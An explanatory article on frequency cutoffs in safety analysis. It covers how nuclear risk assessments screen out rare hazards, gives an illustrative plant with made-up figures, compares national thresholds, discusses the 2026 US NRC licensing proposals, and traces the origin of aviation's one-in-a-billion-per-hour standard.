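# Frequency cutoffs that screen rare events out of safety analyses

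## What a frequency cutoff does in a safety analysis

A frequency cutoff is a rate of occurrence below which a safety analyst leaves an event out of the analysis or gives it weaker treatment. Nuclear engineers use cutoffs to decide which floods, earthquakes and aircraft crashes a plant's safety case has to cover. Aircraft certification uses a related figure of about one in a billion per flight hour, and some safety rules use a word instead of a number, letting analysts disregard any event they judge "incredible". All of these are based on the idea that some events are too rare to be worth studying or building against. In the sorting step, called screening, engineers "screen out" the events they drop and "screen in" the ones they keep.

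### One plant, from list to result

Analysts at a nuclear plant list every event they can think of that might disturb it, then estimate how often each one would occur. Idaho National Laboratory's teaching slides on risk define frequency as the number of occurrences in a defined interval, which for power plants is usually a year. Because frequencies span such a wide range, engineers write them as powers of ten. An event at 10⁻² per year happens on average once a century, and one at 10⁻⁶ per year happens on average once in a million years.

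The analysts at this plant drop every event rarer than 10⁻⁶ per year. For each remaining event, they estimate the chance that it would lead to reactor core damage and multiply that by the event's frequency.

| Event | Frequency per year | Chance of core damage if it happens | Core damage frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of power from the grid | 5 × 10⁻² | 1 in 100,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Break in a cooling pipe | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 500 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
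| River flood over the dyke | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 20 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Large aircraft hits the reactor building | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | not estimated | dropped |
| Meteorite strikes close enough to wreck the plant | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | not estimated | dropped |
| Reported total | | | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The plant's owner reports a core damage frequency of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, or one such accident in 400,000 years of operation. That total includes nothing for the aircraft or the meteorite, because nobody calculated their contributions.

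These numbers are made up, except for the meteorite's frequency, but real safety reports have the same form. One example is the report that EDF Energy publishes for the UK EPR, a reactor design for Britain. It shortens the list of external hazards by screening, then gives core damage frequencies for internal fires, internal floods and the "screened in" external hazards.

### Events, sequences and sizes

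Each row of the table summarizes a lot of modelling. The initiating event is the first disturbance in an accident, and it differs from the hazard that causes it. An extract from the 2022 American standard on the subject, on the website of the standards seller GlobalSpec, uses a hurricane as an example. The plant may shut down automatically, the operators may shut it down by hand, or it may keep running through the storm. If it keeps running, there has been a hazard but no initiating event.

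An accident sequence follows the initiating event. The *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), illustrates the term with a parachutist. Her jump is the initiating event, and then the main parachute and the reserve both fail. An analyst calculates the frequency of this sequence by multiplying the number of jumps per year by the chance that the main parachute fails, and then by the chance that the reserve fails if the main one has failed. Two other paths, in which either the main parachute or the reserve opens, end safely.

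A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) does this for a whole plant. Under NRC guidance, an analysis counts as a PRA only if it describes the scenarios that lead to undesired consequences and estimates how often each would occur. Core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all sequences that end in severe fuel damage. Analysts screen initiating events before doing most of this work, so when they drop an event, they also drop every sequence that starts with it, including any that nobody has yet thought through.

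Floods, earthquakes and meteorites bring a further complication, since they come in all sizes. For these, analysts use an exceedance frequency, which is how often per year they expect the hazard to exceed a given size. The meteorite row shows how this works. Its figure comes from Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues (2026), in *Screening of Other External Hazards in Generation III+ and Generation IV Nuclear*, who work for the reactor vendor Westinghouse. They start from a published formula for impacts anywhere on Earth by objects wider than L kilometres:

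frequency per year = 1.84 × 10⁻⁶ × L⁻²·³⁵⁴

For objects wider than 100 metres this gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴ per year, and for objects wider than a kilometre about 2 × 10⁻⁶. To get the frequency for a single site, the paper splits the size range into bands and calculates how near an object in each band would have to land to do damage. Objects 25 to 50 metres across arrive about once in 115 years. On the paper's deliberately pessimistic assumptions, the blast from one would do damage out to 24 kilometres, or over about 3.5 millionths of the Earth's surface, so a given plant suffers such a strike about 3 × 10⁻⁸ times a year. The sum over all the bands is 6 × 10⁻⁸ per year. An analyst therefore has to specify a size and a place before judging whether "a meteorite" is rarer than one in a million per year, and the same is true of "a flood".

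The unit of time can also mislead. A year has 8,760 hours, so a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour comes to nearly 9 × 10⁻⁶ per year in a machine that runs continuously. The hourly figure is therefore about nine times looser than a cutoff of 10⁻⁶ per year, although it looks a thousand times stricter.

### Three kinds of screening

The invented plant dropped events in only one way. *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's survey of practice in six countries, distinguishes three ways of doing so.

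In deterministic screening, the analyst applies a rule, standard practice or judgement, and does not need a frequency. For example, a plant far enough inland does not need to study tsunamis. Common rules also let analysts drop a hazard that develops slowly enough for operators to deal with it, or one that could do no worse than a hazard the plant can already withstand. Much of this is uncontroversial, but it can also remove events that are not rare. The Nuclear Energy Agency points out that nuclear risk assessments leave out armed conflict and pandemics, which history suggests recur every few decades or centuries. The agency adds that one could therefore argue for also dropping events at 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁸ per year, since the assessments already omit more likely ones. That argument seems weak, because the omission is at least as good a reason to include war in the assessments.

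Absolute frequency screening, the method used in the worked example, applies one fixed cutoff to every plant. The agency again uses a meteorite as its example. It puts the frequency of one more than five kilometres wide at 5 × 10⁻⁸ per year, close to the 4 × 10⁻⁸ given by the formula above, and an analyst might choose to exclude anything rarer. The cutoff can also apply to the core damage a hazard would cause. American analysts may drop a hazard if a demonstrably conservative analysis puts that damage below 10⁻⁶ per year. They may also drop it if the hazard is rarer than 10⁻⁵ per year and would lead to core damage less than one time in ten, which also keeps the frequency of core damage below 10⁻⁶ per year. Under either test, the analysts of the invented plant would have had to address what happens after the aircraft hits.

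Even a fixed cutoff can be applied in different ways, because the frequency of a rare hazard is uncertain and the rules seldom specify which estimate to compare with the cutoff. The agency cites small coolant leaks in pressurised water reactors, where the estimates run from 10⁻⁶ per year at the 5th percentile to 10⁻³ per year at the 95th. If the distribution is lognormal, a spread that wide makes the mean about nine times the median. A hazard with the same spread and a median of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per year would then have a mean near 3 × 10⁻⁶, so a cutoff of one in a million per year would exclude it if analysts used the median but not if they used the mean.

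In relative screening, the threshold depends on the plant. The analyst may calculate the chance of core damage there if the event occurs and compare it with a set value, or may check whether the event would add noticeably to the plant's total risk. According to Fiely and colleagues, the usual American cutoff of 10⁻⁶ per year is one per cent of 10⁻⁴, and under NRC guidance analysts scale it down for plants whose estimated risk is lower. For a new design with a core damage frequency near 10⁻⁶ from internal causes, the cutoff falls to 10⁻⁸.

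The effect on rare hazards is large. At 6 × 10⁻⁸ per year, the meteorite strike is screened out of the analysis of an older plant but kept in the analysis of a new one, even though it is equally likely at both. The same happens with solar storms. Fiely and colleagues put the frequency of storms stronger than the one of March 1989 at about 2 × 10⁻² per year, and assume that at a new plant at most about one in a million of the resulting power cuts would lead to core damage. That gives a core damage frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per year, which is low enough to screen the storms out under the old cutoff but not under the new one. The Nuclear Energy Agency likewise warns that a criterion tied to a plant's own risk can lead two plants to treat the same hazard differently. This is awkward for anyone comparing two plants, but reasonable for an owner who wants to know what now dominates the risk at one of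 them.

### Three uses of a number

A figure such as "10⁻⁴ per year" may be an acceptance target, a cutoff or a boundary between strict and lighter treatment, and people often quote it without saying which. Readers can tell from how the analysis treats an event that falls below it.

A frequency cutoff removes events that fall below it from the analysis, so they no longer count toward the total. An acceptance target is instead a limit on a result, usually the total itself, and it removes no events. Fiely and colleagues cite a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year as the limit up to which American plants may use risk results to support voluntary changes to their licences. EDF Energy's *Sub-chapter 15.1*, on the UK EPR, similarly compares a calculated core damage frequency with stated safety objectives.

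When a cutoff separates strict from lighter treatment, events below it stay in the analysis but get the lighter treatment. Nuclear designers must show, under conservative rules, that a plant withstands its design basis events. The NRC's *Beyond design-basis accidents* describes less likely accidents as possible sequences that designers did not fully consider because they were "judged to be too unlikely". Analysts still study these sequences to understand what the design can withstand, and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects operators to have equipment and procedures for managing them.

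The invented plant's river flood has a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year. If 10⁻⁴ is an acceptance target for total core damage frequency, the plant meets it easily, and the flood remains one of the largest items in its result. If 10⁻⁴ is the boundary of the design basis, the builders need not raise the dyke to hold back that flood, though the operators may well need portable pumps and a plan. If 10⁻⁴ is a cutoff, the analysis leaves out the flood, and the reported risk falls by two fifths.

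The literature does not always distinguish between these. The Nuclear Energy Agency's summary of quantitative guidance lists values from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹ per year. Some of that range reflects disagreement about how rare is rare enough, and some arises because the table combines frequencies for different things, including floods that a plant must be built to withstand, core damage and large radioactive releases. The agency also complains that many of the documents give no reason for the value they set, which the mix of quantities does not explain. An acceptance target can also become a cutoff in practice if everyone stops considering a failure once a designer has shown that it is rarer than the target.

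### The case for leaving things out

Modelling all possible initiating events is not practicable, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, lists 68 external hazards for nuclear plants, which make 2,278 possible pairs. Those counts don't include pipe breaks or human errors. Analysts will screen out some events whatever the rules say, and a written cutoff at least lets outsiders see what threshold they used.

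A frequency cutoff also lets engineers spend their time on larger risks, as Fiely and colleagues argue at length. They have an interest in the answer, since Westinghouse sells the AP1000, one of the new designs for which the lower cutoff creates extra work, but their figures are useful. Of the AP1000's estimated core damage frequency of 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ per year, an allowance for earthquakes makes up 41 per cent and fire 32 per cent. Even if every meteorite strike in their pessimistic estimate destroyed the core, meteorites would add under 3 per cent. Refining the meteorite estimate would take time away from work on fire and would probably change nothing in the design.

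They also make an argument that depends more on consequences than on rarity. If a volcanic super-eruption buries everything within 60 miles, or an object more than 1.5 kilometres wide hits the Earth, the state of one reactor hardly matters to people who are already dead or facing global disaster. This is persuasive for the largest events but not for much smaller ones. Half of the estimated meteorite frequency comes from objects 25 to 50 metres wide, which would wreck a district but leave people in neighbouring districts alive, and a damaged reactor upwind would matter a good deal to them.

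There is also some support for cutoffs. According to a research report for the ONR, external hazards have historically not dominated the risk at plants designed for such hazards down to a frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year. That support is limited, because the Nuclear Energy Agency finds that external hazards now account for a growing share of the risk as engineers remove internal faults.

A common safeguard is a bounding analysis, in which the analyst makes every assumption pessimistic and drops the event only if the result is still small. American analysts must also walk round the plant to check that their reasons for dropping a hazard hold there. The Canadian standard of 2017 sets the strictest condition, that screening "shall not affect the assessment of risk". That is the right condition, but it is hard to meet because the analyst has to know roughly how much risk an event would add, which is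 the work that screening is meant to avoid.

At the invented plant, the analysts dropped the aircraft crash, which they estimated at 4 × 10⁻⁷ per year. If most such crashes left the core intact, the omission did not matter. If every crash destroyed the core, the true core damage frequency is 16 per cent higher than the owner reported. The harm could rise by much more than that, because an aircraft that breaks the core may also break the building meant to contain the release. The estimate might also be wrong, and the analysts might have dropped many other events in the same way. When does an event dropped for its rarity still matter to the decision the analysts were asked to inform?

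## How nuclear licensing sorts events by frequency

American regulators were leaving rare accidents out of licensing before they had frequency estimates for any of them. In the late 1950s, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked applicants to identify each plant's "maximum credible accident", the worst accident a reasonable engineer would find plausible. Applicants had to show that this accident would not expose people living nearby to a dangerous dose of radiation, but they did not have to consider anything worse.

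The AEC's siting criteria of 1962 turned this idea into a calculation. For a water-cooled reactor, the accident was usually a complete break in the largest cooling pipe. Analysts assumed that the damaged fuel released a fixed share of its radioactive material into the containment building, including half of its iodine, and that the building stayed intact and leaked only at its design rate. They worked out how far away a person would have to stand to receive no more than 25 rem in two hours, a dose about eighty times what an American gets from natural sources in a year. The owner had to control all the land within that distance.

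Clifford Beck, an AEC licensing official, conceded around 1960 that nobody could define "credible" objectively and that analysts could never be sure they had examined every potential accident. The calculation also assumed that the containment would hold, so the "maximum" accident was only the worst one that met this condition. Reactors grew several times larger during the 1960s, and by about 1966 the AEC's advisers feared that a molten core in one of the new plants could breach the containment.

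### Farmer's curve and the Reactor Safety Study

In *Siting Criteria* (1967), F. R. Farmer, who led safety work at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, rejected the distinction between credible and incredible accidents. He pointed out that an "incredible" accident is often a combination of ordinary faults, such as a worn part and a gauge that reads wrongly, while some "credible" accidents are extremely unlikely. He wanted designers to plot every accident they could find on one graph, with the estimated release of radioactive iodine along the bottom and the estimated frequency up the side. A sloping line, now called the Farmer curve, separated acceptable from unacceptable accidents.

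On logarithmic scales the line had a slope of about −1.5:

permitted frequency ∝ (size of release)⁻¹·⁵

An accident that releases ten times as much radioactivity must therefore be about 30 times rarer. In an invented example, if the line allows a release of 1,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) at 10⁻⁴ per year, it allows 10,000 curies at about 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 100,000 curies at 10⁻⁷. A slope of −1 would have kept frequency times size constant, but Farmer deliberately made the line steeper to be stricter about large accidents.

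With this kind of curve, no accident is excluded just for being rare, because a large enough release is unacceptable at any frequency. The curve's weakness is that it applies to each accident separately. Ten accidents with releases of the same size, each just below the curve, will together produce releases of that size nearly ten times as often as the curve allows. A designer can also bring an accident under the curve by describing it as two separate accidents.

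Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) for the AEC and its successor, the NRC. The study estimated accident frequencies for two American plants and put the frequency of core melting at about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or once in 20,000 years of operation. Large pipe breaks, the main focus of licensing, contributed little to that figure. Most of it came from small leaks and from routine disturbances followed by several equipment failures or human errors, much as Farmer's argument would suggest.

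The study's summary rated a hundred reactors about as likely as meteorites to kill a thousand people, but the comparison left out later deaths from cancer. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its numbers, and the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. The Lewis group still wanted regulators to make more use of the study's method, which became the basis of the PRAs that plants use today.

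### Frequency bands for advanced reactors

American designers of advanced reactors can now use a method derived from Farmer's curve. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, published it in 2019 under the name Licensing Modernization Project, and the NRC endorsed it in June 2020. The method sorts whole accident sequences into bands by their mean frequency per plant-year. It uses plant-years because one plant may contain several small reactors.

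| Band | Frequency per plant-year | Dose target at the band's lower edge |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrences | 10⁻² or more | 1 rem |
| Design basis events | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² | 25 rem |
| Beyond-design-basis events | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ | 750 rem |

The doses are those a person at the site boundary would receive. Between 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁷, the frequency falls by a factor of 200 while the permitted dose rises by a factor of 30, which gives a slope of about −1.6, close to Farmer's. The method also sets separate limits on the total risk from all sequences together, which addresses the main weakness of his curve. If a sequence's uncertainty range spans two bands, the designer has to consider it under the rules for both.

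Because the bands apply to sequences, a single initiating event can appear in several of them. At the invented plant in the earlier worked example, the grid fails 5 × 10⁻² times a year. The plant almost always withstands the failure, and that sequence is an anticipated occurrence. In one failure in 100,000 the core is damaged, and that sequence has a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, exactly at the bottom of the lowest band.

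Unlike many such numbers, 5 × 10⁻⁷ has a stated origin in a goal the NRC set in 1986, that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of dying in an accident. Americans' accidental death rate was then about 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year, so the goal works out at 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year. A sequence rarer than that cannot breach the goal on its own, even if it kills everyone nearby. That is a good reason for setting the boundary there, but the goal covers only individual deaths, not how rare it should be for a city to lose its farmland or water supply. The boundary is more a change of treatment than a strict cutoff, because designers still keep rarer sequences in the PRA and check them for cliff-edge effects, where a slightly worse event has much worse consequences.

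### What happens below the design basis

An event outside the design basis may still be subject to regulation. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule of July 2026, notes that risk studies and operating experience repeatedly led the agency to regulate events that the original designers had not been told to consider. These include a station blackout, in which a plant loses all its alternating-current power, and a routine disturbance in which the control rods fail to shut the reactor down. Each has its own regulation, which owners must comply with whatever frequency their analysts calculate for the event.

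The broadest American rule of this kind is 10 CFR 50.155, which the NRC adopted in 2019 in response to the 2011 Fukushima accident. Its main requirement specifies a plant condition to prepare for, regardless of how often an event might cause it. The owner must assume that a natural event has cut off all alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water, and must have a plan and equipment to keep the core and the spent fuel cool and the containment working. In practice, the owner needs portable pumps and generators, connection points for them, and staff who have practised using them. The rule also requires instruments that show the water level in spent fuel pools, and plans for large fires and explosions.

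This avoids the main difficulty with a cutoff, because nobody has to predict the flood or earthquake that causes the damage. However, the rule requires owners to protect the portable equipment only against natural events as large as those in the plant's design basis. A larger flood could submerge the equipment just when it is needed. NRC staff had proposed using the newer hazard estimates that the agency ordered plants to produce after Fukushima, which were higher at many sites. The commissioners voted three to two against writing them into the rule, and the majority chose to deal with them plant by plant.

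European regulators bring more of these events into the design, under the name "design extension conditions". The designer analyses them with realistic models instead of pessimistic ones, but still has to show that the plant can handle them. The Western European Nuclear Regulators Association divides them into two groups. In the first, the designer must show that the plant can prevent severe fuel damage, for example after losing all its normal and emergency power. In the second, the designer assumes that the fuel has melted and examines whether the plant can limit the release. This second analysis does not depend on how the fuel melted, so it still applies if the analysts overlooked the cause.

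Finnish nuclear plants must withstand external events with a frequency above 10⁻⁵ per year under the full design rules. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency, exceptional external events rarer than that are treated as design extension conditions. In Finland, 10⁻⁵ is therefore a boundary between strict and lighter treatment, and an analyst who read it as a cutoff would drop events that Finnish designers have to address.

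### How national numbers compare

The Nuclear Energy Agency's survey of external hazards compares national frequency values. The table below shows some of them, separating those that allow an analyst to drop a hazard from those that set the size of hazard a plant must withstand.

| Country or body | What the value applies to | Value per year | Mean or median? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Values for dropping a hazard** | | | |
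| United States, 2013 industry standard | Core damage from the hazard | 10⁻⁶ | Mean |
| Canada, existing plants | Large release caused by the hazard | 10⁻⁷ | Not given |
| ASAMPSA_E, a European research project | Fuel damage from the event | 10⁻⁷, or 1% of the plant's total if that is lower | Not given |
| Switzerland | Core or fuel damage from the hazard | 10⁻⁹ | Not given |
| **Values for what a plant must withstand** | | | |
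| Finland | External events | 10⁻⁵ | Median |
| Germany | Earthquakes | 10⁻⁵ | Median |
| Germany | Floods | 10⁻⁴ | Not given |
| Russia | Natural hazards | 10⁻⁴ | Not given |
| Russia | Human-made hazards | 10⁻⁶ | Not given |

The American and Swiss cutoffs for core damage differ by a factor of a thousand. Fiely and colleagues put the frequency of a meteorite strike at 6 × 10⁻⁸ per year. An American analyst using the 10⁻⁶ cutoff can drop this hazard even if every strike damages the core. A Swiss analyst using the 10⁻⁹ cutoff would have to show that fewer than one strike in 60 does. The Swiss guideline, however, also allows analysts to drop a hazard that has a negligible effect on the result. Physical differences between the two countries' plants are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

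Many of the documents give no reason for their numbers. A 2016 report from the International Atomic Energy Agency, included in the Nuclear Energy Agency's survey, lets analysts drop a group of linked hazards if they add less than 10 per cent to the frequency of large early releases from internal faults, but it gives no technical basis for the 10 per cent. Without a recorded reason, a later regulator can't easily tell whether the number still suits a new kind of plant.

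Most of the values in the table are also given without specifying whether they apply to a mean or a median. Germany uses the median for earthquakes but doesn't specify either for floods, so even its own two values are not quite comparable.

Some national rules avoid estimating very low frequencies directly. For nuclear plants, German designers multiply the wind or snow load expected once in 50 years by 1.5, which gives a load with a frequency of roughly 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per year. For sea level, the Finnish guide starts from the height expected once in 100 years and adds two metres plus an allowance for waves. Engineers can check a once-in-a-century sea level against tide records, but not one expected once in 100,000 years. However, nobody knows exactly how rare a flood two metres higher would be, and its frequency will vary along the coast.

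### When the cutoff is larger than the risk

A fixed cutoff can become too high as plants get safer. Fiely and colleagues report that the AP1000, which relies on gravity and natural circulation for emergency cooling, has a core damage frequency from internal events of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per year. The usual American cutoff of 10⁻⁶ per year is two and a half times that.

Suppose an analyst omits a hazard that would damage the core 9 × 10⁻⁷ times a year. At an older plant with a total core damage frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the omission lowers the reported risk by less than 2 per cent. For the AP1000, the omitted hazard would contribute more than twice as much to core damage frequency as all internal events combined, and including it would raise the total for all hazards, 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, by about 40 per cent. Readers of the risk assessment could not tell that it might omit the largest threat to the plant.

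Scaling the cutoff down with the plant's own risk, as the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.200 requires, avoids this. But at about 10⁻⁸ per year, analysts have to estimate frequencies that lie far beyond any observation. The treatment of solar storms by Fiely and colleagues shows the problem. Nobody has recorded a flare much larger than the biggest of recent decades in 400 years of sunspot observations. With no events in 400 years, they use a standard statistical estimate that counts half an event:

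0.5 ÷ 400 = 1.25 × 10⁻³ per year

They then assume that such a storm would lead to core damage at most about one time in a million, giving 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Adding this to the 2 × 10⁻⁸ from smaller storms brings the total to just over 2 × 10⁻⁸ per year, which is too high for the plant to drop the hazard from its safety analysis.

The analysis uses the same one-in-a-million figure for larger storms as for storms that only cut off the grid, although it assumes that the larger storms also disable instruments and control systems. If losing those systems made core damage ten times as likely, the larger storms would contribute 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ and the total would rise by more than half. The conclusion depends mainly on this guess about the plant's response, which another century of sunspot records would do little to improve.

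One of their proposed remedies is to set the cutoff at one per cent of the risk from all hazards, which would be about 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the AP1000. This seems fairer than comparing an external hazard with internal faults alone. But much of that risk is the allowance for earthquakes, so a designer who was more pessimistic about earthquakes would raise the cutoff for every other hazard and could exclude more meteorite strikes from the analysis. The meteorite estimate of 6 × 10⁻⁸ would still exceed the AP1000 cutoff, so analysts would still have to do the detailed work that the proposal is meant to save.

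Fiely and colleagues are right that this work may have no effect on the design. But their examples don't justify going back to a cutoff of 10⁻⁶, which could screen out a hazard larger than everything the analysts had modelled. A better compromise might be to let the analyst stop at a rough, pessimistic estimate and include it in the reported total. The AP1000's owner would then report an extra 6 × 10⁻⁸ for meteorites without having to refine it.

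### The American revisions of 2026

Two American rule changes in 2026 take different approaches to frequency. The first, Part 53, is a voluntary route to a licence for commercial reactors, and the NRC affirmed its final version on 25 March. According to Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, risk assessment is largely a supplement under the older Parts 50 and 52 but central under Part 53, where it informs emergency planning, security and the classification of safety equipment. Applicants propose their own risk measures and performance objectives. They are also expected to cover external hazards, interactions between reactors at the same site, and risks from unfamiliar fuels and coolants.

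The second change would write frequency thresholds into the guidance for the older routes. In Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, President Trump told the NRC to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" so that safety assessments would focus on "credible, realistic risks". The agency responded on 1 July 2026 with a 553-page proposal combining 17 sets of changes. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying the proposal would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". He hoped the commissioners would consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

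The rule on thresholds was apparently still a proposal in late November 2026, after the NRC had finished other rules under the order. In October it completed one on reusing government test data, which it called its first major change to reactor regulations under the order (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*). Another, on contested licence hearings, followed on 3 November (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*).

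#### Why the NRC wants thresholds

The NRC's general regulations use the term "design basis events" to determine which equipment counts as safety-related, and therefore needs the strictest quality controls, but they do not define the term. Applicants have worked from a list of accidents in the agency's review manual, which suits large water-cooled reactors but fits other designs badly. An applicant with a reactor cooled by gas or molten salt may have to analyse accidents that could hardly happen in it, and gets little help from the list in finding the accidents that could.

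The proposed rule would define design basis events and beyond-design-basis events, and leave the frequency cutoffs to a draft guide, DG-1454, so that an applicant could justify different cutoffs without asking for an exemption. Applications made 180 days or more after the rule takes effect would have to use the definitions, and existing owners could choose to adopt them.

*Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter to Nieh from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of outside experts, gives the draft guide's thresholds for initiating events.

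| Category | Frequency per reactor-year | Required analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Design basis event | 10⁻⁴ or more | Traditional conservative methods, to show that safety-related equipment can cope |
| Beyond-design-basis event | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, or named in a regulation | Realistic methods, with a check for cliff-edge effects and adequate layers of protection |
| Non-credible event | Below 10⁻⁶, or excluded by qualitative criteria | None, unless another regulation requires it |

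In the middle category, analysts may also count on ordinary equipment that the event leaves undamaged. The 10⁻⁴ threshold separates strict from lighter treatment, while events below the 10⁻⁶ threshold are excluded from the analysis. The NRC acknowledges that adopting the definitions could remove some events from consideration altogether. Station blackouts and failures to shut down would stay because they have their own regulations. An analysis that derives from the 1962 calculation and assumes a large release from the fuel would also stay.

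#### How strict the thresholds are

The draft guide specifies which frequency estimate to use, avoiding a fault that the Nuclear Energy Agency found elsewhere. Analysts compare the thresholds with the upper 95 per cent confidence bound, which is stricter than using the mean. For a lognormal estimate that is uncertain by a factor of ten either way, the upper bound is nearly four times the mean. The aircraft crash excluded from the invented plant's analysis had a mean frequency of 4 × 10⁻⁷ per year. With that uncertainty, its upper bound would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, so it would stay in the analysis as a beyond-design-basis event. The plant's meteorite strike would still be excluded. Using the upper bound is sensible because it makes a hazard harder to exclude when the applicant knows less about it.

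Even so, the cutoff may be too high for the safest new designs. With the same spread, an event could have a mean frequency of up to 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ and still count as non-credible. If an event at that limit led straight to core damage, its frequency would be two thirds of the AP1000's total core damage frequency from internal events. Under another part of the same package, owners could use risk results to justify changing a plant without prior approval if the change added less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year to core damage frequency. That limit is higher than the AP1000's total from internal events, though the owner would also have to maintain safety margins and layers of protection.

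The 10⁻⁶ cutoff also seems inconsistent with the NRC's existing practice. The agency cites its guides on tornado and hurricane winds as examples of data-backed thresholds that already work. Under those guides, a plant must withstand winds with an exceedance frequency of 10⁻⁷ per year. American designers therefore already plan for storms ten times rarer than the new guide's cutoff for credible initiating events.

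According to the NRC, initiating events provide a workable threshold without the full risk assessment that thresholds for sequences would typically require. The older licensing routes do not require such an assessment. However, an initiating event's frequency does not indicate how severe the resulting accident might be. The cutoff excludes an event at 8 × 10⁻⁷ that destroys the containment but keeps one at 2 × 10⁻⁶ that does little damage. Under the Licensing Modernization Project, a sequence at 8 × 10⁻⁷ would stay in the analysis, because the lowest band extends down to 5 × 10⁻⁷.

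An event's category also depends on which failures the analyst includes in the initiating event. Suppose a valve fails once in 1,000 years and a backup system fails one time in 50. If the analyst counts only the valve failure, the frequency is 10⁻³ per year and the event belongs in the design basis, but if the analyst counts both failures together, the frequency is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year and the event moves to the lighter category. The draft guide limits when an applicant may count the independent failure of a non-safety system as part of an initiating event, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asks the staff to explain those limits more clearly.

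#### The advisory committee's reservations

The committee supports the rule in general and considers the thresholds viable, with several reservations. It suggests that limits on consequences within each category, as in the Licensing Modernization Project, might describe the risk more accurately. Such limits would restore the consequence axis of Farmer's graph. The same package already takes consequences into account for reactor sites by requiring equipment to withstand rarer hazards if its failure would do more harm.

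The committee also warns of confusion, because the new definition of a design basis event differs from the one in the Licensing Modernization Project. An engineer using both methods could apply the same phrase to an initiating event in one and a whole sequence in the other, with different thresholds for each. The committee urges the staff to look for other contradictions and gaps, because the NRC is changing so much so quickly. The agency will have to do this while losing experienced people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those leaving were among the most senior, FedScoop reports.

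The committee's most serious reservation is about reactors with little operating history. The draft guide treats compliance with the older regulations as enough to show that a plant has adequate layers of protection. The committee accepts this for large water-cooled reactors but doubts it for new designs. The rules on station blackout and failure to shut down exist because operating experience with water-cooled reactors revealed those weaknesses, and they keep such events in the analysis whatever their estimated frequency. A reactor with a new coolant may have equally important undiscovered weaknesses, and no regulation would keep the resulting events in the analysis if an analyst estimated their frequency at less than 10⁻⁶. The committee suggests that these designs may need a separate assessment of their layers of protection. As an example, it notes that in some microreactors a power surge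 without a shutdown could do far more harm than a loss of cooling, but the draft siting guidance does not make clear whether applicants have to assess it.

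## Aviation's "extremely improbable" standard

Aircraft regulators apply frequency limits mainly to failures inside the aircraft, such as the loss of flight controls, and less to outside events like the floods and meteorites that nuclear analysts screen. In the United States and Europe, designers of large airliners must show that any system failure that would kill several people is "extremely improbable". By convention, engineers take this to mean about one in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

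### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, gives the history in an advisory circular, a document that explains an acceptable way to comply with a rule. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), British officials put the frequency of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that hazards from aircraft systems caused 10 per cent of these accidents, and they set the resulting frequency as the upper limit for a new aircraft:

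10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

This limit covered all catastrophic system failures together. To check it directly, an applicant would have had to estimate the frequency of every such failure and add the results, which the officials considered impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic "failure conditions" and gave each an equal share of the limit:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

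A failure condition is a state of the aircraft, such as having no hydraulic power, and several combinations of faults can lead to the same condition.

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Severe accidents from all causes | 10⁻⁶ per flight hour | Experience, to the nearest power of ten |
| Share caused by aircraft systems | One tenth | Rough estimate |
| Limit for all catastrophic system failures | 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | Policy choice |
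| Number of catastrophic failure conditions | 100 | Assumption |
| Limit for each condition | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | Convention of equal shares |

Only the first two values describe real accidents, and both are approximate. If systems had caused 20 per cent of accidents instead of 10, the same steps would have given 2 × 10⁻⁹. The officials assumed the figure of 100 rather than counting, and they could have given a larger share to the conditions that are hardest to prevent.

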